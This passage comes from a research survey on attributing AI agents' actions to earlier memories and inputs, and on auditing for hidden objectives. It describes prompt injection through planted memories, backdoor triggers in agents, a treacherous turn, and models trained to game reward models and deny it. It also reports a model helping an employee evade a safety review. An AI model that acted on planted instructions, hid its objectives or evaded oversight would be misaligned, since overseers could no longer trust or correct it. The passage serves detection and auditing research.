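Suppose a language-model agent walks the corridor. At step 1 it reads a sign pointing left, and at step 2 it writes "turn left at the end". The agent turns left even if an investigator deletes either the sign or the note, so neither deletion shows that the deleted passage matters. To measure the memory effect, the investigator instead changes the sign to "right" and lets the agent write its note again. The agent then turns right, so the effect is 1. Changing the sign but keeping the old note only tests which of two contradictory passages the model follows.

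Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, separate the origin of an action from the steps that relay it. They labelled more than 1,300 agent histories with one primary cause each. A typical primary cause is a malicious instruction inside a tool's output. For some unsafe actions, they also labelled the chain of later steps that carried the cause forward. Allowing only one primary cause keeps the labels consistent, but no single cause would be correct for the matching agent, which needs both of its cues.

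A note can also help an agent that makes little use of its content. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) covers an agent whose memory held only condensed lessons from past tasks. Removing the lessons lowered the agent's success on all four sets of web-browsing tasks, but changing their meaning did not consistently lower it. An investigator who had only removed the lessons might have concluded that the agent was following their advice.

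### Likelihood gains

A language model gives a probability to any piece of text, including the action it ended up taking. In *The Why Behind the Action*, researchers used this to score each part of an agent's history. They split the history into components C_1, …, C_n, each of which is one message, tool result, retrieved memory or reasoning step. They then revealed the components to the model in order and recorded the log-probability of the action a after each one:

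ψ_i = log p(a | C_1, …, C_i)

The score of a component is the gain when it appears:

g_i = ψ_i − ψ_{i−1}

Next, they scored each sentence s in the components with the largest gains. Drop measures how much removing the sentence lowers the action's log-probability, and Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action alone:

Drop(s) = log p(a | C_1, …, C_i) − log p(a | C_1, …, C_i without s)

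Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C_1, …, C_i)

The final score is Drop + Hold. The term for the full text cancels, which leaves

log p(a | s) − log p(a | C_1, …, C_i without s)

The score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything else up to that point, which helps separate redundant sentences from irrelevant ones. If two sentences each give the cue, removing either one changes nothing, so Drop is 0 for both, as it is for an irrelevant sentence. With Hold included, each copy still scores 0, but an irrelevant sentence scores −1 bit if the model is undecided without a cue. However, two sentences that matter only jointly also score 0 each, the same as two copies.

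The calculation also ignores everything after C_i. A sentence can score highly even if a later message cancelled it before the agent acted.

### Eight constructed cases

The researchers tried the method on eight histories generated by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and used the same model to compute the scores. They designed seven of the cases and took the other from a public benchmark. Memory drove the agent's behaviour in three cases and tools in five. The agent behaved ordinarily in four cases and undesirably in the other four, for example by obeying a malicious instruction in an email.

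In one memory case, the agent was a family financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal. When a user was considering an expensive gaming laptop, it advised them to look for a cheaper one. The user bought the laptop anyway and reported a month later that it had helped them earn $800. When the user asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the assistant recommended buying it. The user's report about the laptop had the largest gain of any component, and the sentence about the $800 ranked first within that report.

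In the other two memory cases, the component with the largest gain was text the agent had written. A delivery agent moved a parcel from the front door to the garage because of heavy rain, and the top component was its own memory update rather than the user's weather report. A fitness coach recommended gentle exercise, and the top component was its earlier reply about the user's knee injury rather than the user's message describing it. The agent's own text may score well partly because its wording is close to the final answer's.

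To check the sentence scores, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% when sentences were ranked by Drop alone. These percentages equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may come from just two components. Even if the 16 were independent, 15 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 99%.

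The labels also record what looked relevant to readers, which may not be what the model used. Rewriting the laptop story and checking whether the assistant still recommended the chair would test the financial case more directly, but the researchers do not report doing this. The eight cases show that the method can find a cause that is fairly obvious to a reader. They provide little evidence of how often it would be right on a history of a thousand steps, or when the cause is not obvious.

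### Why the order decides the credit

When the gains are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel:

g_2 + g_3 + … + g_n = ψ_n − ψ_1

The total credit depends only on the starting and ending probabilities, so giving more to one component leaves less for the others. Suppose the model gives each turn a probability of 50% when it lacks the information to choose. For the matching agent, the probability stays at 50% after the first cue and rises to 100% after the second, so the second cue gets the whole bit of credit. For the repeated-cue agent, the probability rises to 100% after the first showing, so the second showing gets no credit. Memory Lens conditions backwards from the present, so it divides the credit the opposite way in both cases.

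Measuring influence by changes in log-probability can also distort attribution. An action written in words has a tiny probability until the history mentions its subject. For example, a user's question about a chair might raise the probability of one exact reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, and a memory the agent then retrieves might raise it to nearly one. Each is credited with about 10 bits, although the question may only have supplied the topic while the memory determined the recommendation.

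### Asking about one part of an action

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one part of an action at a time, because a single ranking of "important" passages mixes the sources of different parts. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, for example, the decision to cancel may come from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message.

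The A3Bench benchmark contains 1,396 questions about actions by two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B. The questions ask which policy an action followed, where a value in it came from, which earlier failure led to it, or what caused unsafe behaviour. Each question has one labelled source, typically five steps before the action. GPT-5.6 proposed the labels and people checked them. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was also plausible, then settled those cases by discussion.

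Liu and colleagues' own method uses small models in place of the agent's model, which outsiders often can't access. It generates an alternative action that lacks the part being explained, such as going ahead without a particular reservation number. It then calculates how sensitive a small model's preference for the real action over the alternative is to each word of the history, giving extra weight to words related to the question. Three small models each produce a ranking, and when they disagree, a fourth model chooses among their top candidates. The table compares this system with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general-purpose models they tested, on 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions.

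| Question | Source found by the small models | Source found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe behaviour? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The small models struggled most with tracing a value, and in 73% of their mistakes on this task they picked a later mention of the right information. In one case, an agent found a customer's ZIP code in an old order and used it twice. The system picked the first use instead of the order record. This error is serious for someone investigating memory because it replaces the old observation with a recent copy.

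Liu and colleagues also tested likelihood gains, again with small models. The top-ranked component was the labelled source for 26%, 7% and 0.1% of questions, depending on the model. The 0.1% is about one question in 1,041, which is worse than guessing, so that model probably ranked the same kind of irrelevant component first almost every time. Removing one component at a time and measuring the drop in likelihood did better, at 45%, 34% and 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods because neither received the question and the small models had not taken the actions. Still, these results are much weaker than those from the eight constructed cases.

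Liu and colleagues define a source in A3Bench by the visible history and explicitly distinguish it from a cause inside the agent's model, so the benchmark does not measure reliance in the sense of the memory effect. On actions by Qwen3.5-9B, some small models were better at finding the labelled sources than Qwen3.5-9B itself, even though the small models would often have acted differently. A method can therefore score well by tracing where information came from, without showing how a particular agent used it.

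### Judging from the transcript

Another approach is to give the whole transcript to a language model and ask which step caused the outcome. The usual test is Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, with the decisive mistake in each labelled by people. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% for finding the exact step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original results as 25.5% on the part of the benchmark with agent teams designed by an algorithm and 8.8% on the part with teams designed by hand.

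Those figures are out of date. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.2% and 29.3% with Claude Opus 5. The system turns the transcript into a graph that shows which later steps reused earlier work, then follows the links back from the failure. Opus 5 scored 46.4% and 22.4% from the transcript alone, so most of the improvement since the first results comes from better models.

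How the steps are presented matters more for weaker models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 20.6% to 48.4% on the algorithm-designed part.

Accuracy on this benchmark can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* identifies the position of the labelled step as the main problem. If mistakes cluster at certain points in a run, a method can score well by guessing those points without understanding the transcript, so the paper recommends reporting how much a method improves on that guessing. In figures that Liu and colleagues collected, random guessing found 19.1% of the labelled steps in the algorithm-designed part of the benchmark, more than any of three ways of prompting GPT-4o.

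Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed runs but the right step in only 6.9%. A judge's explanation can therefore sound right while pointing to the wrong step. Even a correct answer identifies a mistake, which may not be the observation the agent relied on.

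### Rerunning the agent

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's open-source tool, changes a step and reruns the agent from there. It can resample an action from the same model, force a chosen action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. Because the agent's choices are partly random, the tool repeats each run K times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

To test step k, Shah's tool keeps everything before k, redraws the action at k by letting the model choose again, and continues to the end. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the original action may have mattered. But redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so an early step can seem to matter when it didn't. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the last step where redrawing still clearly changes it, and calls this step the point of commitment. In a demonstration, a support agent gives a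 refund after being tricked by a customer's message. The tool selects the step at which the agent decided to refund, not the later step that issued the money.

The remembered-cue agent always makes the same choice after the same history, so redrawing its actions would change nothing, and no step would show an effect. Replacing the cue and running the agent forward would reverse its turn. An investigator interested in memory should therefore use the tool's options for replacing observations or editing the history. These options measure the total effect, so using them would also reverse the wall-hugging agent's turn.

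When a failure requires two bad steps, the tool can use Shapley values to divide responsibility between them. It keeps some of the original actions, redraws the rest, and averages over many random orderings of the steps how much each one adds to the chance of failure. Shah tested this on a simulated process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The first step received 0.44, the second 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about 0. The three values summed to 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91.

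That exact value implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which cuts the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second cuts it to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, which exceeds the total of 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would attribute the failure only to the second step.

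In another simulation, one of three steps was decisive, and the tool found it. These tests show that the calculations work on small artificial processes. Shah does not report the tool's accuracy on real agents with known causes, or how much computation a typical analysis takes. For a run of 20 model calls with K = 20, redrawing every step in turn would take 4,200 calls, and computing Shapley values would take more.

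A faithful rerun also needs the original conditions. Shah notes that hosted models' outputs can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, so the tool reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. It does not cover agent tools with real side effects. If the agent has stored memory, the investigator needs its notes as they were at the time of the decision, because they may have changed since.

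### Finding faults in a stored memory

An error in a stored memory can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, a system may save a user's preference correctly, overwrite it months later and then give a wrong answer in a new conversation. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added code to four memory systems to record which operation created, changed or retrieved each piece of text. These records form a graph that links an answer to the messages it came from. They then labelled the earliest decisive fault in each of 160 wrong answers.

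MemTrace, a diagnostic program, uses the question and the correct answer to search for relevant messages. A language model then inspects each operation that used those messages. If an operation worked properly, the model follows its output to the next operation, and continues until it finds the fault. A variant drops the links between operations and lets the model search a list of all of them. The table gives results with GPT-5.4, averaged over the four memory systems.

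| Method | Faulty operation found | Tokens per wrong answer | Minutes per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log as plain text | 18.8% | 1.17 million | 0.9 |
| Follow the graph | 38.1% | 1.88 million | 4.1 |
| Search the operations | 46.3% | 0.30 million | 1.0 |

Which of the new methods worked better depended on the memory system. Following the graph was slightly better for Mem0, which rewrites its memories often, finding 59% of the faults compared with 55% for searching. In EverMemOS, where more errors came from retrieval and answering, searching found 35% of the faults and following the graph found only 7.5%.

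Deng and colleagues did not rerun the memory systems to confirm each fault. They judged this too expensive, and unreliable because a later operation can still fail after an earlier one has been corrected. They have some indirect evidence that the diagnoses are useful. When they used an automatic optimizer to rewrite only the Mem0 prompts that MemTrace had identified as faulty, Mem0's score on a set of questions about long conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Without the diagnoses, the same kind of optimization lowered the score to 44.7%.

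MemTrace requires a wrong answer and a known correct answer to compare it with. It would not help with the financial assistant, whose memory worked as designed and whose advice was not clearly wrong.

### Detecting memories that redirect an agent

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for retrieved memories that make an agent stray from its task, including ones planted by an attacker. In its example, an agent books a flight using five retrieved memories. A routine-looking memory directs the payment to an attacker, and only changing that memory prevents the theft. Another memory looks suspicious but is harmless.

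To label such memories, they save the agent's state just before an action and run it forward twice, once with the original memories and once after a language model has removed any harmful instruction from one of them. They record whether the next action changed, whether an attack or rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task succeeded. They repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result. The rewriting keeps harmless facts, so the labels cover only harmful influence. An ordinary memory that decided the action may be left unchanged and therefore show no effect.

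Rerunning the agent for each memory while it works would be slow, so Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the labels from what is known before the action. This was about 20 times faster. On three collections of attacks against an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model caught 67%, 73% and 55% of the harmful memories, with false alarms limited to 10% of the other memories. The best language model they asked to rank the memories, Claude Opus 5 with examples, caught 53%, 56% and 40%.

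Most flags would still be wrong when harmful memories are rare. In the third collection, about 41 of every 1,000 memories were harmful. The detector would catch about 23 of them and wrongly flag 96 harmless ones. That error rate can be acceptable for a defence that only rewrites flagged memories, but a flag is weak evidence that any particular memory is harmful.

The predictions depended heavily on the agent's situation. In the second collection, the detector's average precision, which summarises accuracy across all thresholds, fell from 0.61 to 0.47 without the recent history, and to 0.39 when that history was shuffled. Whether a memory matters evidently depends on the situation. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions, so if an attacker plants two copies of an instruction, both can get a harmless label.

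### How far one memory shifts an action

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, measured the influence of individual memories directly. Their agent played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and wrote lessons about its important decisions after each game. They then returned to each of those decisions and calculated the agent's action probabilities without the new lesson (P) and with it (P′). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

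D = ½ KL(P ‖ A) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ A)

A is the average of P and P′, and KL(P ‖ A) is the sum over actions of P log₂(P/A). D is 0 bits when the lesson doesn't change the action probabilities and 1 bit when P and P′ have no action in common. If the agent has two possible actions and a lesson lowers the chance of one from 90% to 60%, D is about 0.09 bits.

Most of the 2,785 lessons had values close to zero, and a small minority had much larger values. Some lessons from good decisions made the agent less likely to repeat those decisions, and some lessons from mistakes made the mistakes more likely.

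Yin and colleagues used these measurements to choose which lessons to keep. On 402 new tasks, an agent that kept every lesson succeeded 73.4% of the time. Keeping only lessons with a large effect raised this to 74.9%, but also requiring the effect to be in the right direction raised it to 96.3%. These agents could respond strongly to a memory without using it well, like the robots that changed their movements without choosing the right tray.

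The measurement can miss a lesson's effect in two ways. In ALFWorld it covers only the first token of each action, which is roughly the verb, so a lesson that changes where the agent puts a plate may appear to have no effect. It also tests each lesson at the decision that produced it. A lesson may have no effect there because the agent would have acted the same way without it, but it could still change a later decision in a less familiar situation.

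## What these methods can show about hidden objectives

Attribution identifies which past input changed a decision, but not what goal the decision served. Two agents with different goals can therefore have identical attribution scores.

Suppose the cue in the corridor shows which side a parcel is on, and a battery charger stands on the same side in every recorded episode. One agent has learned to collect the parcel and the other to reach the charger. Both remember the cue and turn towards the side it indicates. Over 100 episodes, each agent has a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 139 and a transfer entropy of 1 bit. If a blank cue leaves both agents undecided, integrated gradients attributes 0.5 to the cue in both networks. Reversing the cue reverses both agents' turns, so the memory effect and the total effect are 1 for each agent.

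To distinguish the agents, an investigator has to separate the parcel from the charger. Suppose both agents see a notice at step 5 that the charger is now on the other side. The parcel agent still follows the cue, while the charger agent turns the other way. Attribution would then show that only the charger agent relies on the notice. But the investigator would need to suspect that the charger mattered before adding a notice about it.

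*The Why Behind the Action* describes a similarly ambiguous case, in which a customer asks about a delayed shipment and a customer-service agent issues a refund. Attribution traces the refund to a memory of earlier refunds that earned high scores. The agent might be seeking high scores or repeating an action it found in its notes. An investigator could rewrite the memory so that discounts earned the high scores instead. If the agent then offered a discount, a fixed habit of giving refunds could not explain its behaviour.

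### Evidence of an aim

An agent with an aim should reach the same outcome in situations that require different actions. For a remembered item, a possible outcome and a situation s, an investigator can measure:

E_s = P(outcome | item remembered, s) − P(outcome | item replaced, s)

Suppose two agents turn at random at the junction unless they saw a lamp at step 1. After seeing the lamp, one agent always turns left and the other turns towards the charger, which is visible from the junction. For both agents, the lamp changes the chance of a left turn by 0.5 wherever the charger is, so the memory effect is always 0.5. But the outcomes differ, with E_s always +0.5 for the charger-seeking agent. For the agent that always turns left, E_s is +0.5 when the charger is on the left and −0.5 when it is on the right.

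Two situations are too few to establish an aim. An agent that turns towards the brighter side would produce the same results if the charger had a light on it. Blocking the usual route, turning off the light or moving the agent to another building would rule out more alternative explanations of this kind. The evidence is strong when one remembered item steers many later decisions towards one outcome in varied situations. Failure in an unfamiliar situation is harder to interpret, because an agent can have an aim without knowing how to achieve it there.

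This pattern can also have an innocent cause. A note that a user is vegetarian should affect every restaurant booking an assistant makes. The investigator therefore has to check whether the outcome is part of the agent's stated task.

### Aims in the weights and aims in memory

Training can put an aim in a network's weights. An agent trained to reach chargers looks for one in every episode, whatever it saw earlier. Attribution might identify the sign that showed the agent where the charger was, but no past input explains why the agent was looking for a charger. If an investigator erased the agent's memory, it would start looking for the charger again.

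An observation can also activate an aim that is already in the weights. For example, the agent might seek the charger only after seeing a blue lamp. Attribution can trace this behaviour to the lamp, but a blue lamp doesn't suggest a charger, so the investigator still has to work out the aim from what the agent does next. Erasing the memory of the lamp stops the behaviour only until the lamp appears again, so an agent that behaves well after the erasure may still have the aim.

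Finally, an observation can give the agent an aim. An example is a note in stored memory with the instruction to end every trip at the charger. Attribution is most useful in this case because the text it finds describes the aim. Deleting the note and any copies the agent has made should remove the aim.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) distinguishes detecting that a model has a misaligned objective from finding out what the objective is, and notes that linear probes address only detection. Attribution can help with either task, but it directly reveals what the objective is only when a past input states it.

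### A signal that appears once in 10,000 episodes

Suppose the remembered-cue agent turns the wrong way whenever it has seen a particular pattern on the wall, which appears in one of every 10,000 episodes. The chance that 1,000 recorded episodes don't include the pattern is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

About 90% of the time, the log contains nothing for Granger causality or transfer entropy to detect. A log needs about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of recording the pattern at least once.

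Even with an unlimited log, the pattern's score would be tiny. Someone who knows the cue is uncertain about the turn only because the pattern might have appeared. The pattern therefore can't supply more information than its own entropy:

H = −0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0015 bits

This is about an eighth of the median false score that Papadopoulos and Psannis found in the contribution game between agents that had never met. If the analysis leaves out the cue, the pattern scores zero, because left and right turns are equally common with or without it.

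The pattern has the largest possible effect on the turn, but its average score is small because it is rare. Transfer entropy computed for a single moment gives the reversed turn a score of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Looking for individual surprising actions is therefore more promising than ranking observations by average score.

But ordinary mistakes are surprising too. If the agent turns the wrong way in 1% of other episodes, a log of 10,000 episodes contains about 100 mistakes. Suppose the log also contains 1,000 irrelevant details that each appear in only one episode. By chance, about ten of these details will appear in an episode with a mistake, and each will seem to explain the wrong turn as well as the pattern does.

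Gradients can miss the pattern for a different reason. Suppose the network measures how closely the wall resembles the pattern, on a scale s from 0 to 1, and follows the cue with probability:

F = 1 − 10 × max(0, s − 0.9)

F is 1 whenever s is at most 0.9, and it falls to 0 when the match is exact. In ordinary episodes s stays well below 0.9, so the slope is zero. Integrated gradients also gives the wall a score of zero if s stays below 0.9 from the baseline to the ordinary episode. If the investigator has an episode that contains the pattern, the path crosses the threshold and the pattern gets the full change of −1. Integrated gradients can therefore explain a reversal that the investigator has already recorded, but it may not reveal one that has not yet happened.

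Experiments that replace observations can reveal the pattern only if one of the replacements contains it. If an investigator tries walls from 20 random episodes, the chance that any of them shows the pattern is 0.2%. A 95% chance again takes about 30,000 episodes. The investigator can also invent unusual observations, but there may be too many to try. A ten-step signal with four possibilities at each step has more than a million versions.

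### Searching for planted triggers

Security researchers study this problem by planting triggers, inputs that make a trained system switch to harmful behaviour. Some have trained policies to respond to patterns spread over time. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers that consist of several actions by an opponent or another outside party. The method needs a simulator but not the agent's weights.

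The search builds a tree of possible action sequences. At each branch, it tries either a random action or one close to the best action found so far. It scores each sequence by how badly the agent performs:

Q = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) × (−r_t) ]

Here r_t is the agent's reward at step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that can reduce the weight of later rewards. The search concentrates on high-scoring sequences, then replays the best candidates to check that they reliably cause the harmful behaviour.

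Chen and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, each racing an opponent to a goal, and on controllers for a simulated wireless network. The controllers differed in how readily the trigger activated them. Each method ran 500 searches of up to 1,000 episodes per task. The table gives the share of searches that found a working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second agent to look for triggers.

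| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Wireless network, responsive to trigger | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Wireless network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Wireless network, barely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in unaltered agents. Random search did well on the four-legged robot, so its trigger was fairly easy to activate by accident. Elsewhere, Plan2Cleanse's guided search was clearly better than random search, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge it can miss rare triggers.

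The search looks for sequences that lower the agent's reward, so it would miss a hidden objective that leaves performance on the main task unchanged. Chen and colleagues' method lets investigators substitute another measure of harm, but they need to know what kind of harm to look for.

The results also don't show whether the method can find triggers that an agent has to remember. In the formal model, the state the policy receives already includes whether the trigger is active, so the policy needs no memory. If a search found a trigger for an agent with memory, measuring the memory effect of each step would show which parts of the trigger the agent relied on.

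### Planted triggers that an agent must remember

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme on detecting planted triggers. One of its tasks, Colorful Memory, adds randomly coloured walls to Minigrid-Memory, the object-matching task. Researchers trained some agents to choose the wrong object after seeing a certain pattern of wall colours. The pattern is out of sight by the time the agent chooses, so the agent has to remember both the object and the pattern. The researchers thought the recurrent memory this requires might make altered agents harder to detect.

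The programme's most direct evidence for gradients comes from LavaWorld, a task in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. One team calculated how each agent's action scores and value estimates responded to small changes in observations that did not contain the trigger. In the team's example, a clean agent's attributions included negative scores that discouraged it from entering the lava, while an altered agent's did not. A classifier trained on both kinds of agent, using these gradients and a measure of how random the agents' actions were, reached an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered agent a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, and guessing would give 0.5. The classifier reached 0.98 without adjustment in a version with randomly placed lava. These figures do not measure whether the classifier could identify the trigger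 or explain how the trigger changed the agent's behaviour.

These results show that a planted trigger can leave traces in gradients even when it is absent, unlike in the wall-pattern example. But neither version of LavaWorld requires memory. The classifier also needed agents already labelled as clean or altered, which an investigator with a single unfamiliar agent may not have.

Researchers in the programme also tried to create a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well until its observers can no longer stop it. They rewarded this behaviour in simple environments, but ordinary training never produced it. Planting similar behaviour deliberately was easy. Tests with planted triggers may therefore not represent hidden objectives that arise in other ways.

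Finding a trigger doesn't prove that the agent has an aim. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop similar weaknesses by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds.

### Audits of language models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's replies during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

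Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of the exercise in July 2025 with AI agents as the auditors. Single agents found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early guesses. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the model's training data and using tools to examine its internal state were key to success. Because Anthropic used the same model to develop and test the agents, the success rates may not apply to other models.

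Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version of the model. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations, country populations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit the flaws and to deny doing so. The model also exploited five flaws that they had left out of the second stage, though the documents had described them. This kind of evidence points to an aim, because very different actions, including some that the second stage never rewarded, all serve to raise the model's score.

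Attribution to past inputs would be of limited use here because the objective is in the weights. One sample reply about photosynthesis ends by recommending documentaries about plants. Attribution would probably identify the user's question as the cause, since it set the topic, but that would not explain why the model recommends films in so many unrelated conversations.

Neither asking the model questions nor having it write text in another role exposed the objective in the public version. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, revealed one feature that was active both when the model exploited several different flaws and on the training documents about those flaws. However, the feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical content, and the researchers are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

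AuditBench covers many more hidden behaviours. For this benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives results for some of the tools, each added to ordinary chat.

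| Added tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| The audited model writes the user's messages in many situations | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings for the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated test of harmful behaviour | 30.9% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

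The best tools produced many varied situations. Tools that examined or changed a model's internal activity helped in audits of some models but made audits of others less successful. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. In the group hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

None of the 13 tool configurations was an attribution method, but changing an earlier input helped expose a hidden behaviour in one case. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, which ordinary chat rarely revealed. When auditing agents used a tool that made such a model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agents to compare how the model treated users from different AI companies, and they found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

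### Finding the inputs without finding the rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that attribution can help narrow a search. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. Each decision came with ten fields of information, and a rule used between one and four of them. In one scenario, a model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields included how closely people were supervising it and whether logging was on.

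An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes along with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 others. The table covers models that were not trained to explain themselves. The gradient tool is relevance patching, a method related to plain gradients that gives each field a score. The auditor's field score is out of 100 and falls when the auditor misses a relevant field or names an irrelevant one.

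| Fields in the rule | Correct predictions, examples only | Correct predictions, with gradient tool | Field score, examples only | Field score, with gradient tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0 | 56.7 |

For rules with four fields, the gradient tool raised the field score by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. Knowing which inputs matter falls far short of knowing the rule that combines them, and even knowing the rule doesn't reveal the model's aim. A model that breaks the policy only when logging is off might be avoiding detection, or it might have learned the rule without any further purpose. In *Pando* the rules came directly from training, so there was no deeper objective to find.

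Gradient methods were the only internal tools that consistently improved predictions, by about 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient methods' scores mostly reflected whether a field affected the decision, while the other tools' scores depended more on which field it was or showed little pattern. When models gave false explanations, an auditor who relied on the explanations predicted 73.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 75.0% for an auditor without them and 78.7% for one with relevance patching. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked slightly better than any internal tool.

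All ten fields were in the current input, so *Pando* does not test memory. The rules were also simple, and the auditor received a list of the fields that might matter. An agent's history, by contrast, contains thousands of possible causes that nobody has labelled in advance.

### Useful leads and false assurance

Experiments can strengthen the evidence for a suspected explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds unexpected replies from language models, edits the prompts and checks whether the behaviour changes. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly avoid a safety review, and the system traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest,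 and bold".

Each investigation used 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about one to two dollars. An investigator who has already found a suspicious decision can therefore test its likely causes cheaply, and can use attribution to help choose which to test first.

Investigators are most at risk of false assurance when they examine ordinary behaviour and find nothing suspicious. A log of 1,000 episodes usually misses the wall pattern, and gradients on those episodes can be exactly zero. High attribution scores can also be falsely reassuring. If every score attributes the charger-seeking agent's decisions to the parcel cue, its behaviour looks fully explained.

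Tools can also make an investigator's judgment worse. On AuditBench, trying to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditing agents followed these false leads. Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve the answers overall. They helped in some cases, but in others they missed the relevant information or misled the agent.

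The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier audits of models with implanted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had implanted, so success with implanted objectives may not carry over to natural ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that such tools have not clearly helped auditing agents, but it relies on this same study or on other work led by Karvonen.

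Attribution provides the strongest evidence when it produces a specific lead that an experiment can confirm. Finding no high attribution scores is much weaker evidence that an agent has no hidden objective, especially if the investigator has seen only a narrow range of situations.

None of the studies cited here tested Granger causality, transfer entropy or integrated gradients across time steps on an agent with a hidden objective. Memory drove the agent's behaviour in three of the eight cases in *The Why Behind the Action*, but none had a planted hidden objective. The language-model audits involved hidden objectives but did not attribute decisions across an agent's history. The Colorful Memory agents would suit a direct comparison because their trigger, a wall pattern, is known and they have to remember it. Such a test could give each method the same ordinary episodes, then add a few that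 contain the trigger. It could measure separately whether the method finds the pattern and whether an investigator can work out what the pattern makes the agent do.
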